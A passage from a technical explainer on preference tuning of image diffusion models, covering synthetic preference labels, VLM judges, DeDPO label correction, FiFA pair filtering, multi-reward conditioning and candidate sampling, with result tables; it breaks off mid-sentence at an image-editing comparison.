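| Pair | Score gap | RankDPO weight, scorers agree | RankDPO weight, scorers split | CaPO target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.028 | 0.06 |
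| A over C | 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.073 | 0.09 |
| A over D | 1.8 | 0.569 | 0.377 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| B over D | 1.6 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.44 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.41 |

When the scorers agree, RankDPO gives C over D the smallest weight despite a gap of 1.5, because win shares record only the order of the images and the formula discounts low ranks. When the scorers disagree, win shares partly reflect the size of the gaps, because scorers tend to disagree about images of similar quality.

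### What the labels and the loss contributed

Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL on several versions of the data and tested the resulting models on DPG-Bench, a set of prompts averaging 67 words. To measure prompt following, a question-answering model checks each image against questions derived from the prompt, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Another model rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

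| Training of SDXL | Prompt following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic images, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| SFT on Syn-Pic winners | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic images, human labels | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic images, labels from HPSv2.1 | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic images, labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, Syn-Pic images, five scorers | 79.26 | 0.81 |

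The comparison with random labels best isolates the effect of the labels, because the images are the same. The scorers' labels improved prompt following by about three points over random labels. The comparison with human labels is harder to interpret, because Pick-a-Pic's images are older and smaller than Syn-Pic's. SFT on only the Syn-Pic winners did almost as well as DPO on the human-labeled pairs, so much of the advantage over Pick-a-Pic may come from the newer images.

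RankDPO scored only 0.42 points higher than plain DPO. Random labels, which favor neither image on average, added 1.01 points, presumably by chance or as a side effect of training. The ranking loss may help, but a 0.42-point difference is too small to show that it does.

On GenEval, RankDPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.61 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.70 to 0.74, even though Stability AI had already tuned that model on 3 million human preferences. SDXL improved at counting (0.39 to 0.46) but not at placing objects correctly (0.15 to 0.14). In a user study with 450 prompts, people preferred images from SDXL tuned with RankDPO to those from the original SDXL and the Diffusion-DPO version.

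### The price of a synthetic label

Karthik and colleagues estimate that Syn-Pic cost less than $206, with $185.60 for generating the images and under $20 for scoring them with all five models. They put the cost of Pick-a-Pic at $47,950, assuming 5 cents for each of its 959,000 comparisons, although its users actually worked for free. At the Chinese wages and response times in the previous section, the same comparisons would cost several thousand dollars.

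Syn-Pic's four images per prompt yield about 348,000 possible pairs, so scoring cost less than 0.006 cents per pair, roughly a hundredth of the low estimate for human labeling. Most of the total cost came from generating the images. The whole process is cheap enough for a developer to repeat for each new model, which solves the problem of outdated images. Syn-Pic's cost estimate leaves out the human comparisons used to train the reward models, because other teams had already paid for those.

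### Training on the whole list

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, published in May 2026, introduced a method called Diffusion-LAIR that does without pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* starts from the observation that Pick-a-Pic contains many images for most prompts. Its procedure groups these images into lists of up to 30 (10 for SDXL), scores each image with PickScore, and turns the $N$ scores $r_i$ for a prompt into weights:

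$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

The fraction is the image's share of the total after exponentiation, and subtracting $1/N$ makes the weights add up to zero. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the total goes to the best image. With $\tau = 1$, the images in the example get weights of +0.117, +0.050, +0.022 and −0.189. C now has a positive weight, so the model learns to produce images like it, and only D counts as a bad example. The loss is

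$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LAIR}} = -\sum_i w_i\, s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is again the improvement in denoising, up to a weight for the noise level. The first term rewards the model for improving on images with positive weights and getting worse on the others. The second penalizes large changes in either direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value for each image:

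$$s_i^* = \frac{N}{2\lambda}\,w_i$$

Each image therefore has a finite target. Unlike the DPO loss, this limits how far the model has to worsen on the losers.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-LAIR reached an average ImageReward score of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.17 for the untuned model. It scored 51.4% on GenEval, compared with 43.3% for Diffusion-DPO. Its advantage over Diffusion-DPO was smaller on SDXL, where it scored 1.10 against 1.07 on ImageReward and 59.2% against 57.2% on GenEval.

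The published Diffusion-DPO models learned from human labels and Diffusion-LAIR from PickScore's, so these comparisons change both the labels and the loss. Variants on Stable Diffusion 1.5 help to separate the causes:

- RankDPO, which the team reimplemented in its own training framework, scored 0.40 on ImageReward, only slightly more than Diffusion-DPO. PickScore's labels alone therefore don't seem to explain the gain.
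- Diffusion-LAIR with evenly spaced values in place of the scores, which keeps the order but not the distances, scored 0.58.
- Diffusion-LAIR with only the identity of the best image scored 0.78, close to the full method's 0.81.
- In a smaller test on 100 prompts, lists of at most two images scored 0.72, and lists of up to 30 scored 0.75.

Long lists of images thus add little. A developer with only two scored images per prompt can still get most of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO, provided that the loss uses the scores and sets finite targets.

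### Vision-language models as judges

A general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can also label pairs. The developer shows it the prompt and both images and asks which image is better. The model needs no training on preferences, and the developer can specify what to look for. But this method costs more. Karthik and colleagues estimated that just feeding Syn-Pic's images to GPT-4o would cost over $450, more than 20 times as much as running all five scorers.

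*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measured how often reward models and vision-language models agree with people on the HPDv3 test set and the text-to-image part of MM-RewardBench2. Guessing would score 50%.

| Labeler | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% |
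| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric | 78.3% | 78.9% |

HPSv3 does well on HPDv3, whose training set it was trained on, but falls to 60.2% on the other test. The large general models do much better there. They are probably more accurate labelers for images unlike those in the public preference datasets, though they are expensive.

A vision-language model's choice between two images can depend on which comes first. According to *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, this position bias persists even when developers label the positions or ask the model to reason step by step. The paper's remedy is a written rubric. From a few human-labeled pairs, a vision-language model writes criteria that explain each choice. A separate step checks whether the criteria lead to the human label, and those that fail are revised or discarded. A language model then merges the remaining criteria into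 one set of instructions. In the paper's tests, rubrics raised agreement with people by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points on the two text-to-image sets, without changing the model's weights.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A scorer tends to repeat the same mistake on similar pairs, and more of its labels reinforce the mistake, whereas people's careless mistakes are scattered and tend to cancel out over a large dataset. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposed using a small human-labeled sample to estimate and remove the scorer's repeated mistakes.

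Let $n$ be the number of pairs, of which people have labeled $n_h$. A machine labels all $n$, including those that already have human labels. Write $z$ for the human label and $\hat z$ for the machine's (each 1 or 0, depending on which image wins), and $\ell(\cdot)$ for the DPO loss on a pair under a given label. The DeDPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\hat z) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labeled}} \big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

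The first sum calculates the loss as if the machine's labels were true. The second uses the pairs with both human and machine labels to estimate and correct the resulting error. If people labeled a random sample of the pairs, the two terms with $\hat z$ cancel in expectation. The expected loss is then the same as if people had labeled every pair, however bad the machine's labels are.

The loss is linear in the label, so the correction is equivalent to replacing the label of each human-labeled pair with

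$$\hat z + \frac{n}{n_h}\,(z - \hat z)$$

Suppose people have labeled a quarter of the pairs. The label stays the same where they agree with the machine, but becomes 4 where the machine's label is 0 and the person's is 1. If the machine makes this mistake on four similar pairs and a person has checked one of them, the labels are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average to the correct value of 1. However, a label of 4 makes training unstable, because the loss on that pair can fall without limit as the model separates the images. Only the other pairs and a short training run restrain it.

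The method makes two main assumptions. First, the human-labeled pairs must be a random sample, so a developer who sends people the hardest cases must adjust the formula. Second, the machine labeler must not have learned from those human labels. Otherwise it would reproduce them, the differences would shrink to zero, and its errors on the other pairs would go uncorrected. A pretrained vision-language model meets this condition, but a model that labels its own training data does not.

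Pham and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 pairs from FiFA, a filtered selection of human comparisons, and on 5,000 from HPDv2. They kept 1,250 human labels in each case and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, label the other 3,750 pairs. The table gives the tuned generators' average PickScore.

| Labels and loss | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
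| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

On FiFA, DeDPO matched training on 5,000 human labels, and simply mixing the two kinds of label did clearly worse. HPDv2 is a weak test because quadrupling the human labels made almost no difference. Repeating the tests with different random seeds changed the averages by only about 0.01, but the seeds varied only image generation, not training.

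Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs and CLIP on about 50%, which is no better than chance. If the machine labels are useless, DeDPO should do about as well as DPO trained on the 1,250 human labels alone. With CLIP's labels, this held in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA, DeDPO scored 21.90, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. CLIP's labels are unlikely to explain this, so part of the gain in that setting probably has another cause, such as the larger weights on human-labeled pairs.

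Pham and colleagues also flipped 20% of the human labels at random, to match Qwen's error rate. Plain DPO scored 21.49 with the random errors and 21.71 with Qwen's, possibly because Qwen mostly mislabels close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, while random flips also affect obvious ones. If so, dropping pairs with a narrow reward margin may be the easiest protection against wrong labels.

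Adding more machine labels did not help much. With the number of human labels held at about 1,250, plain DPO peaked at 21.82 with about 8,800 Qwen labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,800. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 throughout. Its correction prevents damage from extra machine labels, but these results don't show that the extra labels bring further improvement. At 5 cents per comparison, the 3,750 human labels DeDPO replaced would have cost less than $190.

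### The scorer's taste as a limit

A generator can learn only what the scorer rewards when it is trained on synthetic labels. Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL with DPO on labels from VILA, which scores visual appeal and ignores the prompt. The tuned model beat the original on 82% of prompts when scored by VILA, but on only 46% when scored by VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Tuning had therefore made the model slightly worse at following prompts. When several scorers are available, Lee and colleagues choose winners from the images that no other image beats on every score, and losers from the opposite end, so the most attractive image and the most faithful one can both be winners.

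Combining scorers doesn't remove a tendency that they share, and reward models trained on human choices share several:

- *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited portraits one attribute at a time and scored 16,000 versions. Reward models trained on human preferences favored attractive faces, even with an empty prompt. ImageReward did so less, possibly because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste.
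- *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimized images directly against HPS and ImageReward. The people depicted, who were diverse at the start, became increasingly White.
- *Position* (2025) collected professional photographs with deliberate blur or grain and wrote prompts that asked for those effects. HPSv3 scored them below clean images that didn't match the prompt.

The last finding implies that some labels will be predictably wrong. If a prompt asks for a blurry, grainy photograph, HPSv3 may mark a sharp image as the winner, and the pair then trains the generator to ignore part of the request.

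Some disagreements between model and human labels are not model errors. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen tended to choose images in the requested artistic style, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even when the prompt asked for a painting. In such cases, Qwen's label may be more useful to a developer who wants better prompt following.

Good evidence suggests that synthetic labels suffice for general improvement. It includes RankDPO's user study, which used human judges, and Diffusion-LAIR's evaluation on GenEval, which checks images with object detectors instead of PickScore, the model that labeled its data. The AI-labeled variant of Diffusion-DPO that Lamba and colleagues describe also supports this conclusion. But these tests average over many ordinary prompts, so a fault that affects a few unusual ones would barely change the results. A small human-labeled sample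 has the same weakness. If a scorer's bias affects 1% of prompts, only about a dozen of 1,250 randomly chosen pairs will reveal it.

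## Choosing which pairs to keep

A reward model can also sort pairs that people have already labeled, so that a developer trains only on the most useful ones. In most Pick-a-Pic pairs, PickScore gives the two images similar scores. Only one person judged each pair, so most people would probably disagree with the labels on many of these closely scored pairs.

### Selecting by reward margin

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced FiFA, a procedure that cuts Pick-a-Pic from about 850,000 pairs to 5,000. It gives every pair a score:

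$$f = \big|r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big| + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log \|e(c) - e_k(c)\|$$

The first term is the reward margin according to PickScore. The second is the prompt's quality $q(c)$ on a scale from 0 to 10. In the third, $e(c)$ is a vector representing the prompt's meaning and $e_k(c)$ is the vector of its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the collection, so the term is larger for unusual prompts. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

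GPT-3.5 rates the prompts, with instructions to favor those of moderate difficulty that could teach a model varied concepts. Typos and repeated words lower the rating, and sexual or otherwise unsafe content sets it to 0. The prompt "BATMAN" scored 3, and a request for a halfling riding a friendly spider scored 9.

The algorithm sorts all pairs by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, with at most five per prompt. Without this limit, a single good prompt could supply many of the selected pairs, because pairs with the same prompt have the same quality and diversity terms. If the limit leaves too few pairs, the algorithm doubles it.

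FiFA's diversity term is an approximation. It measures each prompt's distance from its neighbors in the full collection once, because there are far too many subsets to search for the one whose prompts are most varied as a group. The margin term also has a weakness. Because it is an absolute value, a pair scores just as high when PickScore strongly contradicts the human label as when it strongly agrees. Such contradictions are probably rare, since PickScore was trained on the same labels.

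Selecting pairs by margin lowers the average prompt quality, and the prompt terms counteract this. The average is 6.81 in the full collection but 5.71 among the pairs with the widest margins. Adding the quality term with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 7.84.

### What 5,000 pairs achieved

The table gives average PickScores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts and training times on Nvidia A6000 processors. FiFA's times include scoring the pairs and prompts.

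| Model and training data | GPU hours | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | – | 20.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, all pairs | 56.2 | 21.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, FiFA | 13.6 | 21.64 |
| SDXL, untuned | – | 22.23 |
| SDXL, all pairs | 1,760.4 | 22.73 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 18.3 | 22.76 |

The selection amounts to about 0.6% of the pairs, although Yang and colleagues describe it as less than 0.5%.

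The models in these comparisons differ in more than their training data. For SDXL, the model trained on all pairs was a checkpoint others had released, and Yang and colleagues estimated its training time by timing 20 updates and extrapolating to 1,000. They trained both versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 themselves, but for FiFA they used a learning rate ten times as high and a batch size of 128 instead of 2,048. The full-data run may also have been short, since Fu and colleagues' usual run would take about 100 hours on the faster A100.

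Evaluating with PickScore also favors the selected pairs, because PickScore was used to select them. When HPSv2 was used instead to select 5,000 pairs from HPDv2, SDXL tuned on those pairs scored higher than SDXL tuned on the full dataset on HPSv2 (27.26 against 26.98) but lower on PickScore (22.24 against 22.32).

Human judgments avoid this problem. For each of 400 prompts, Yang and colleagues showed three raters images from the two SDXL versions. The raters preferred FiFA's image 54.8% of the time and the full-data model's 37.0%, a clear lead even though the two models' PickScores are nearly equal. This is the best evidence that a small selection can replace the full collection.

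An experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared the parts of the score. Pairs with a narrow margin gave the worst results. Selecting by margin alone did nearly as well as the full score, while selecting by prompt quality or diversity alone had no particular effect. FiFA also outperformed random selection and selection by the winner's reward, so neither a smaller dataset nor better winners can explain the result.

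Diversity matters more when the collection is repetitive. To test this, Yang and colleagues built a collection from prompts that occurred more than 20 times or shared keywords. FiFA did worse than training on the whole collection when it left out the diversity term, and about equally well when it included the term.

Performance rose with the number of selected pairs up to 5,000 and then fell. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to pairs with narrow margins and poor prompts, and the weaker results below 5,000 to overfitting. The best number probably also depends on the length of training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,000 updates on 128 pairs each, or about 26 passes through the 5,000 pairs.

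Pairs with a wide margin may be the most useful in a short run, despite the concern that a model may have little left to learn from them. This is because Diffusion-DPO reduces a pair's weight only after the model has learned to separate its images. When Yang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the widest margins before applying FiFA, performance dropped significantly.

### The link to optimal design

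Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument from optimal design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to make. Suppose that a reward is a weighted sum of an image's features, with unknown weights, and that $\phi_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two images in pair $i$. If a share $\pi_i$ of all measurements goes to pair $i$, the design matrix is

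$$V = \sum_i \pi_i\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

The uncertainty about the reward margin of pair $i$ grows with $\phi_i^\top V^{-1}\phi_i$. A G-optimal design chooses the shares that minimize the largest of these values. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the same design maximizes the determinant of $V$, which is large when the difference vectors are long and point in many directions. A wide reward margin requires a long difference vector, and varied prompts probably produce difference vectors that point in different directions.

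The argument supports the general idea but not FiFA's particular formula, which never computes $V$ and measures the variety of prompts instead of the variety of image differences. The theorem also assumes that each measurement returns a reward as a number, with some noise. People only choose between images, and a choice reveals little when its outcome is almost certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a choice provides about the scale of the rewards is proportional to

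$$m^2\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin. This peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where 92% of people would choose the same image, and then declines. In theory, then, a selection can be too extreme. But because removing the widest pairs in Pick-a-Pic hurt, few of them are likely to be far beyond that point.

### Harmful images

Some Pick-a-Pic users asked for sexual or violent pictures, and the collection's safeguards did not remove all of their prompts. When a pair comes from one of the remaining prompts, Diffusion-DPO trains the model toward the preferred image, as it does for any other pair.

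Yang and colleagues tested the consequences with three prompts that don't ask for explicit content: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". They generated 200 images per prompt with each model, and three of the researchers labeled every image as harmful or not, based mainly on nudity and vulgarity. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic increased the share of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt. After training on FiFA's selection, the share was lower than for the untuned model.

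The result shows that training on people's real choices can make a model less safe, though three prompts, all about women, can't show how common the problem is. FiFA's safeguard is incomplete because GPT-3.5 checks only the prompts, so an explicit image generated from an innocent prompt would pass.

### Winners that are worse in one respect

An image can win by a wide overall margin and still be worse than the loser in some respect. If the more attractive image wins despite matching the prompt less well, the pair trains the model to follow prompts less closely.

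According to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), nearly half of the winners in Pick-a-Pic have a lower aesthetic score than the loser, and about 40% match the prompt less well as measured by CLIP. Over 70% are worse on at least one of the two measures. If the measures were unrelated, the expected figure would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%, so attractive images in this collection seem no more likely than others to match their prompts. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only −0.07 between the same two kinds of score in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*.

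Such pairs are a particular problem for the latent reward models in the 2025 paper. A latent reward model is built from a diffusion model and scores noisy intermediate images instead of finished ones. Its training adds noise to both images of a human-labeled pair and assumes that the winner is still better. That assumption can fail if the winner is better only in fine detail, because heavy noise hides the detail but leaves a mismatch with the prompt visible.

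The proposed remedy, multi-preference consistent filtering, keeps a pair only if the winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser according to both CLIP and VQAScore. The filter's three versions differ in how much lower the winner's aesthetic score may be than the loser's. Each filtered dataset was used to train a latent reward model, which then labeled new pairs for tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the table, the correlations are for the reward model and the last three columns are for the tuned generator.

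| Allowed aesthetic deficit | Pairs kept | Correlation with aesthetics | Correlation with CLIP | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 511,840 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 5.77 | 45.7% | 21.49 |
| None | 101,573 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 6.39 | 45.8% | 21.61 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 5.95 | 48.4% | 21.69 |
| 1 | 201,885 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 5.75 | 48.6% | 21.47 |

The strictest filter allows no deficit and removes every conflict between the measures, yet its reward model relied less on the prompt than the one trained without a filter. According to the paper, diffusion models easily overfit to visual features because, unlike CLIP, they are not explicitly trained to match images with text. The filter makes this overfitting easier, because when every winner is both more attractive and a better match, a network can predict all the labels from attractiveness alone.

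Allowing a deficit of 0.5 brings back pairs in which the less attractive image wins because it fits the prompt, so the network has to use the prompt to judge them. A deficit of 1 is too large and makes the reward model favor slightly less attractive images. Some conflict between the measures is therefore useful, because the model learns from it which quality matters more.

### Choosing pairs across several rewards

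Lee and colleagues generated new pairs instead of filtering old ones for CaPO, their method that uses calibrated win rates as training targets. They had the model produce 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts. They scored every image with MPS for general preference, VQAScore for match with the prompt, and VILA for visual appeal. Converting these scores to win rates put all three on a common scale from 0 to 1.

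One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score. The program draws the winner at random from the images that no other image dominates (the upper frontier) and the loser from those that dominate no other (the lower frontier). Here is an example with four images and two scores:

| Image | Appeal | Match with prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
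| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Choosing the images with the best and worst averages would give one pair, B over C. The top frontier contains A and B and the bottom frontier contains C and D, so choosing from the frontiers also allows A over C, A over D and B over D. In A over D, the winner matches the prompt less well than the loser, so this method can still produce conflicts. But CaPO's loss limits their effect, because its target gap is only 0.20 for A over D, compared with 0.30 for B over C.

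On SDXL, frontier selection did slightly better than taking the best and worst sums, as measured by the same scorers that selected the pairs. The tuned model beat the original on 79.2% of comparisons under VILA, up from 75.0%. The average VQAScore rose from 0.834 to 0.839, and the win rate under MPS was 61.2% with either method.

In a user study with 200 prompts and five raters per prompt, people preferred CaPO's images to the original SDXL's 54.5% of the time. They preferred CaPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's 52.0% of the time, which could easily be chance with 1,000 judgments.

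### Conditioning on each reward

Jang and colleagues keep the conflicting pairs and tell the model what the conflict is. Their method, MCDPO, describes each pair by a vector $v$ with five entries, one each for the human label, the aesthetic score, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. An entry is 1 if the winner is better on that measure, −1 if it is worse and 0 for a tie. The network receives the vector as an additional input, written in words such as "win tie". Define the model's implicit reward for an image under a given vector as

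$$h(x,v) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x|c,v)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}$$

The loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(h(x^w,v) - h(x^l,v)\big) - \log\sigma\big(h(x^l,-v) - h(x^w,-v)\big)$$

Suppose the winner is more attractive and the loser fits the prompt better. The first term trains the model to favor the winner when the input vector specifies an image that wins on appeal and loses on fit. The second term reverses the vector and trains the model to favor the loser. Within each term, both images share the same prompt and vector, so the unknown $\log Z$, which now depends on the prompt and the vector, still cancels.

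To generate an image, the user requests a win on every measure. The program steers toward the network's prediction for "win" and away from its prediction for "lose".

The experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave each method the same number of training pairs, equal to 18% of Pick-a-Pic. The table shows how often the tuned model beat the original, in rounded percentages. The average covers six scorers.

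| Method and pairs | Average | Aesthetics | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 67 | 63 | 60 |
| DPO, pairs without conflicts | 79 | 84 | 63 |
| DPO, only pairs with conflicts | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 81 | 92 | 58 |
| MCDPO, only pairs with conflicts | 77 | 83 | 56 |

Removing conflicting pairs raised ordinary DPO's average score by 12 points with no change to the network. MCDPO's further gain is small and depends on the measure. Four of the six scorers also supplied entries of MCDPO's vector. On the other two, MCDPO leads filtered DPO by 3.7 points (ImageReward) and 0.1 points (MPS), but it trails by five points on CLIP.

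Some of its advantage also comes from the steering during generation. In a separate test that varied the steering strength independently, the average was 74.5% at the weakest setting and 79.8% at the strongest.

The results on pairs with conflicts are stronger evidence for conditioning. A filter would discard all of these pairs, but MCDPO reached 77% using only these pairs, compared with 59% for DPO. Conditioning is therefore most attractive when pairs are scarce. A developer with a large collection can get most of the benefit by filtering, although the results for latent reward models show that a strict filter can have side effects.

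Conditioning also has drawbacks. Four scorers have to rate every image, and their mistakes limit what the model can learn. The network needs extra layers and a preliminary round of SFT to learn what the vector means. Training can also improve one measure while worsening another. To prevent this, Jang and colleagues randomly set entries to "tie" during training. Without this step, the win rate rose to 96% on aesthetics but fell to 49% on CLIP.

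In their human evaluation on 100 prompts, MCDPO had an average rank of 2.14 among five models, ahead of 2.90 for the next best. The evaluation did not include Filtered DPO.

### How many candidates to draw, and how extreme a pair to take

Developers who generate their own images must decide how many to make for each prompt and which to pair. Making more images widens the gap between the best and worst scores, but with diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations with 8 images, 3.5 with 16 and 4.1 with 32. Each doubling doubles the compute needed to generate the images. Lee and colleagues tried all three numbers and chose 16 as the best compromise.

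A minimum gap can also be too strict. The tuning procedure in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* draws four candidates at each denoising step and converts the highest and lowest scores into probabilities that add up to one. It keeps those two candidates as a pair only if their probabilities differ by more than a threshold, so a higher threshold gives clearer pairs but fewer of them. The tuned model's PickScore rose from 21.22 with a threshold of 0.3 to 21.57 with 0.5, then fell to 21.35 with 0.6.

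The most systematic test comes from a different task, super-resolution, in which a model turns a small or degraded picture into a sharp one. *DP²O-SR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapted two text-to-image models for this task, Stable Diffusion 2 (0.8 billion parameters) and FLUX (12 billion).

For each input picture, the model generated $M$ versions from different random seeds. Wu and colleagues ranked these versions using nine automatic measures of image quality, then paired each of the $N$ best with each of the $N$ worst, giving $N^2$ pairs. They varied both $M$, up to 64, and the ratio $N/M$. A low ratio selects only extreme images. If the scores were normally distributed, the average gap between winners and losers would be about 3.9 standard deviations at a ratio of 1/16, 2.5 at 1/4 and 1.6 at 1/2.

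More candidates generally helped both models, though the benefit shrank as $M$ grew. The best ratio differed:

- The small model did best at 1/4. At lower ratios its reward often rose and then collapsed, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on too few examples. They settled on 32 candidates and the 8 best and worst, which gives 64 pairs per input.
- The large model did best at 1/16, remained stable in most settings and did worse at 1/2. Wu and colleagues settled on 64 candidates and the 4 best and worst, or 16 pairs per input.

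They conclude that larger models can learn from stronger contrasts, while smaller ones need more variety. But the two models also differ in architecture, and only FLUX uses rectified flow, so size may not explain the difference.

The ratios also may not carry over to text-to-image generation. In super-resolution, the input picture fixes the composition and the candidates differ mostly in detail. Images generated from a text prompt differ in many other ways, so an extreme pair may contain more differences unrelated to quality.

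Drawing so many candidates takes a lot of computing time. Generating 64 versions of 30,000 pictures took eight A800 processors 168 hours with the small model and 432 hours with the large one, and scoring took another 72 hours. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs with a wide gap and to inputs whose versions varied widely in quality. This raised the final reward only from 0.645 to 0.651.

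## Where the images come from

The images in a pair can come from the model being tuned, from other generators or from a camera. The source limits how good the winners can be and affects how closely their noisy copies resemble the model's own intermediate images.

### Winners below the model's own level

Half of each DPO update is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred image. The scores from Fu and colleagues showed that SFT on Pick-a-Pic helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harms SDXL. *Diffusion-RPO* reported the same pattern on the HPDv2 test prompts.

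| Score | SD 1.5, before | SD 1.5, after | SDXL, before | SDXL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 26.931 | 27.882 | 27.900 | 27.555 |
| PickScore | 20.948 | 21.499 | 22.694 | 22.069 |
| Aesthetics | 5.554 | 5.817 | 6.135 | 5.847 |
| ImageReward | 0.083 | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.692 |

The two models' aesthetic and ImageReward scores started far apart but ended almost the same. This is consistent with SFT pulling a model toward the quality of its training images, whether the model starts above or below it. If so, training on a winner that is worse than the model's usual output would make the model worse.

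DPO is less sensitive to this problem because it also learns from the losing image. On the same prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's HPSv2 score from 27.900 to 28.082. The gain is not reliable, though, because on another prompt set, Parti-Prompts, the HPSv2 score fell from 27.721 to 27.637 while PickScore rose.

Newer models produce images that are further above the quality of those in Pick-a-Pic. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of Diffusion-DPO on two models with DeQA, an automatic score for image quality. On Parti-Prompts, training on Pick-a-Pic raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's DeQA score from 3.70 to 3.78 but lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's from 4.00 to 3.88. The newer model's PickScore still rose, from 22.54 to 22.75, so checking PickScore alone would have missed the decline.

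### Images from other generators

A developer can get better winners from stronger generators, as Syn-Pic does with its mix of four. But the further the winners are from anything the model produces, the less it can learn from them through DPO alone. *Diffusion-RPO* tested an extreme case with 10,000 pairs for each of three styles: Van Gogh, pencil sketch and winter scene. Each loser was an image from Pick-a-Pic, and the winner was the same image after an editing model converted it to the style.

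The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance between the tuned models' images and the winners. A lower distance means the two sets of images are more alike.

| Training | SD 1.5, Van Gogh | SD 1.5, sketch | SD 1.5, winter | SDXL, Van Gogh | SDXL, sketch | SDXL, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.3 | 20.6 | 16.3 | 28.2 | 16.4 | 21.7 |
| DPO | 91.8 | 34.7 | 63.4 | 152.4 | 137.1 | 99.4 |
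| SFT, then DPO | 47.5 | 24.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

DPO alone did much worse than SFT in all six cases. A likely reason is that the model lowered its loss by making the rejected images less likely, without learning the new style. Running SFT before DPO, the usual remedy for off-policy pairs, gave better results than DPO alone in every case, but beat SFT alone in only two of the six.

The gap between source and model is usually much smaller than this. The most direct comparison between pairs from one model and pairs from several comes from image editing, in which a model changes an existing picture according to an instruction. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *EditHF-1M*, tuned the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit with DPO on two sets of pairs:

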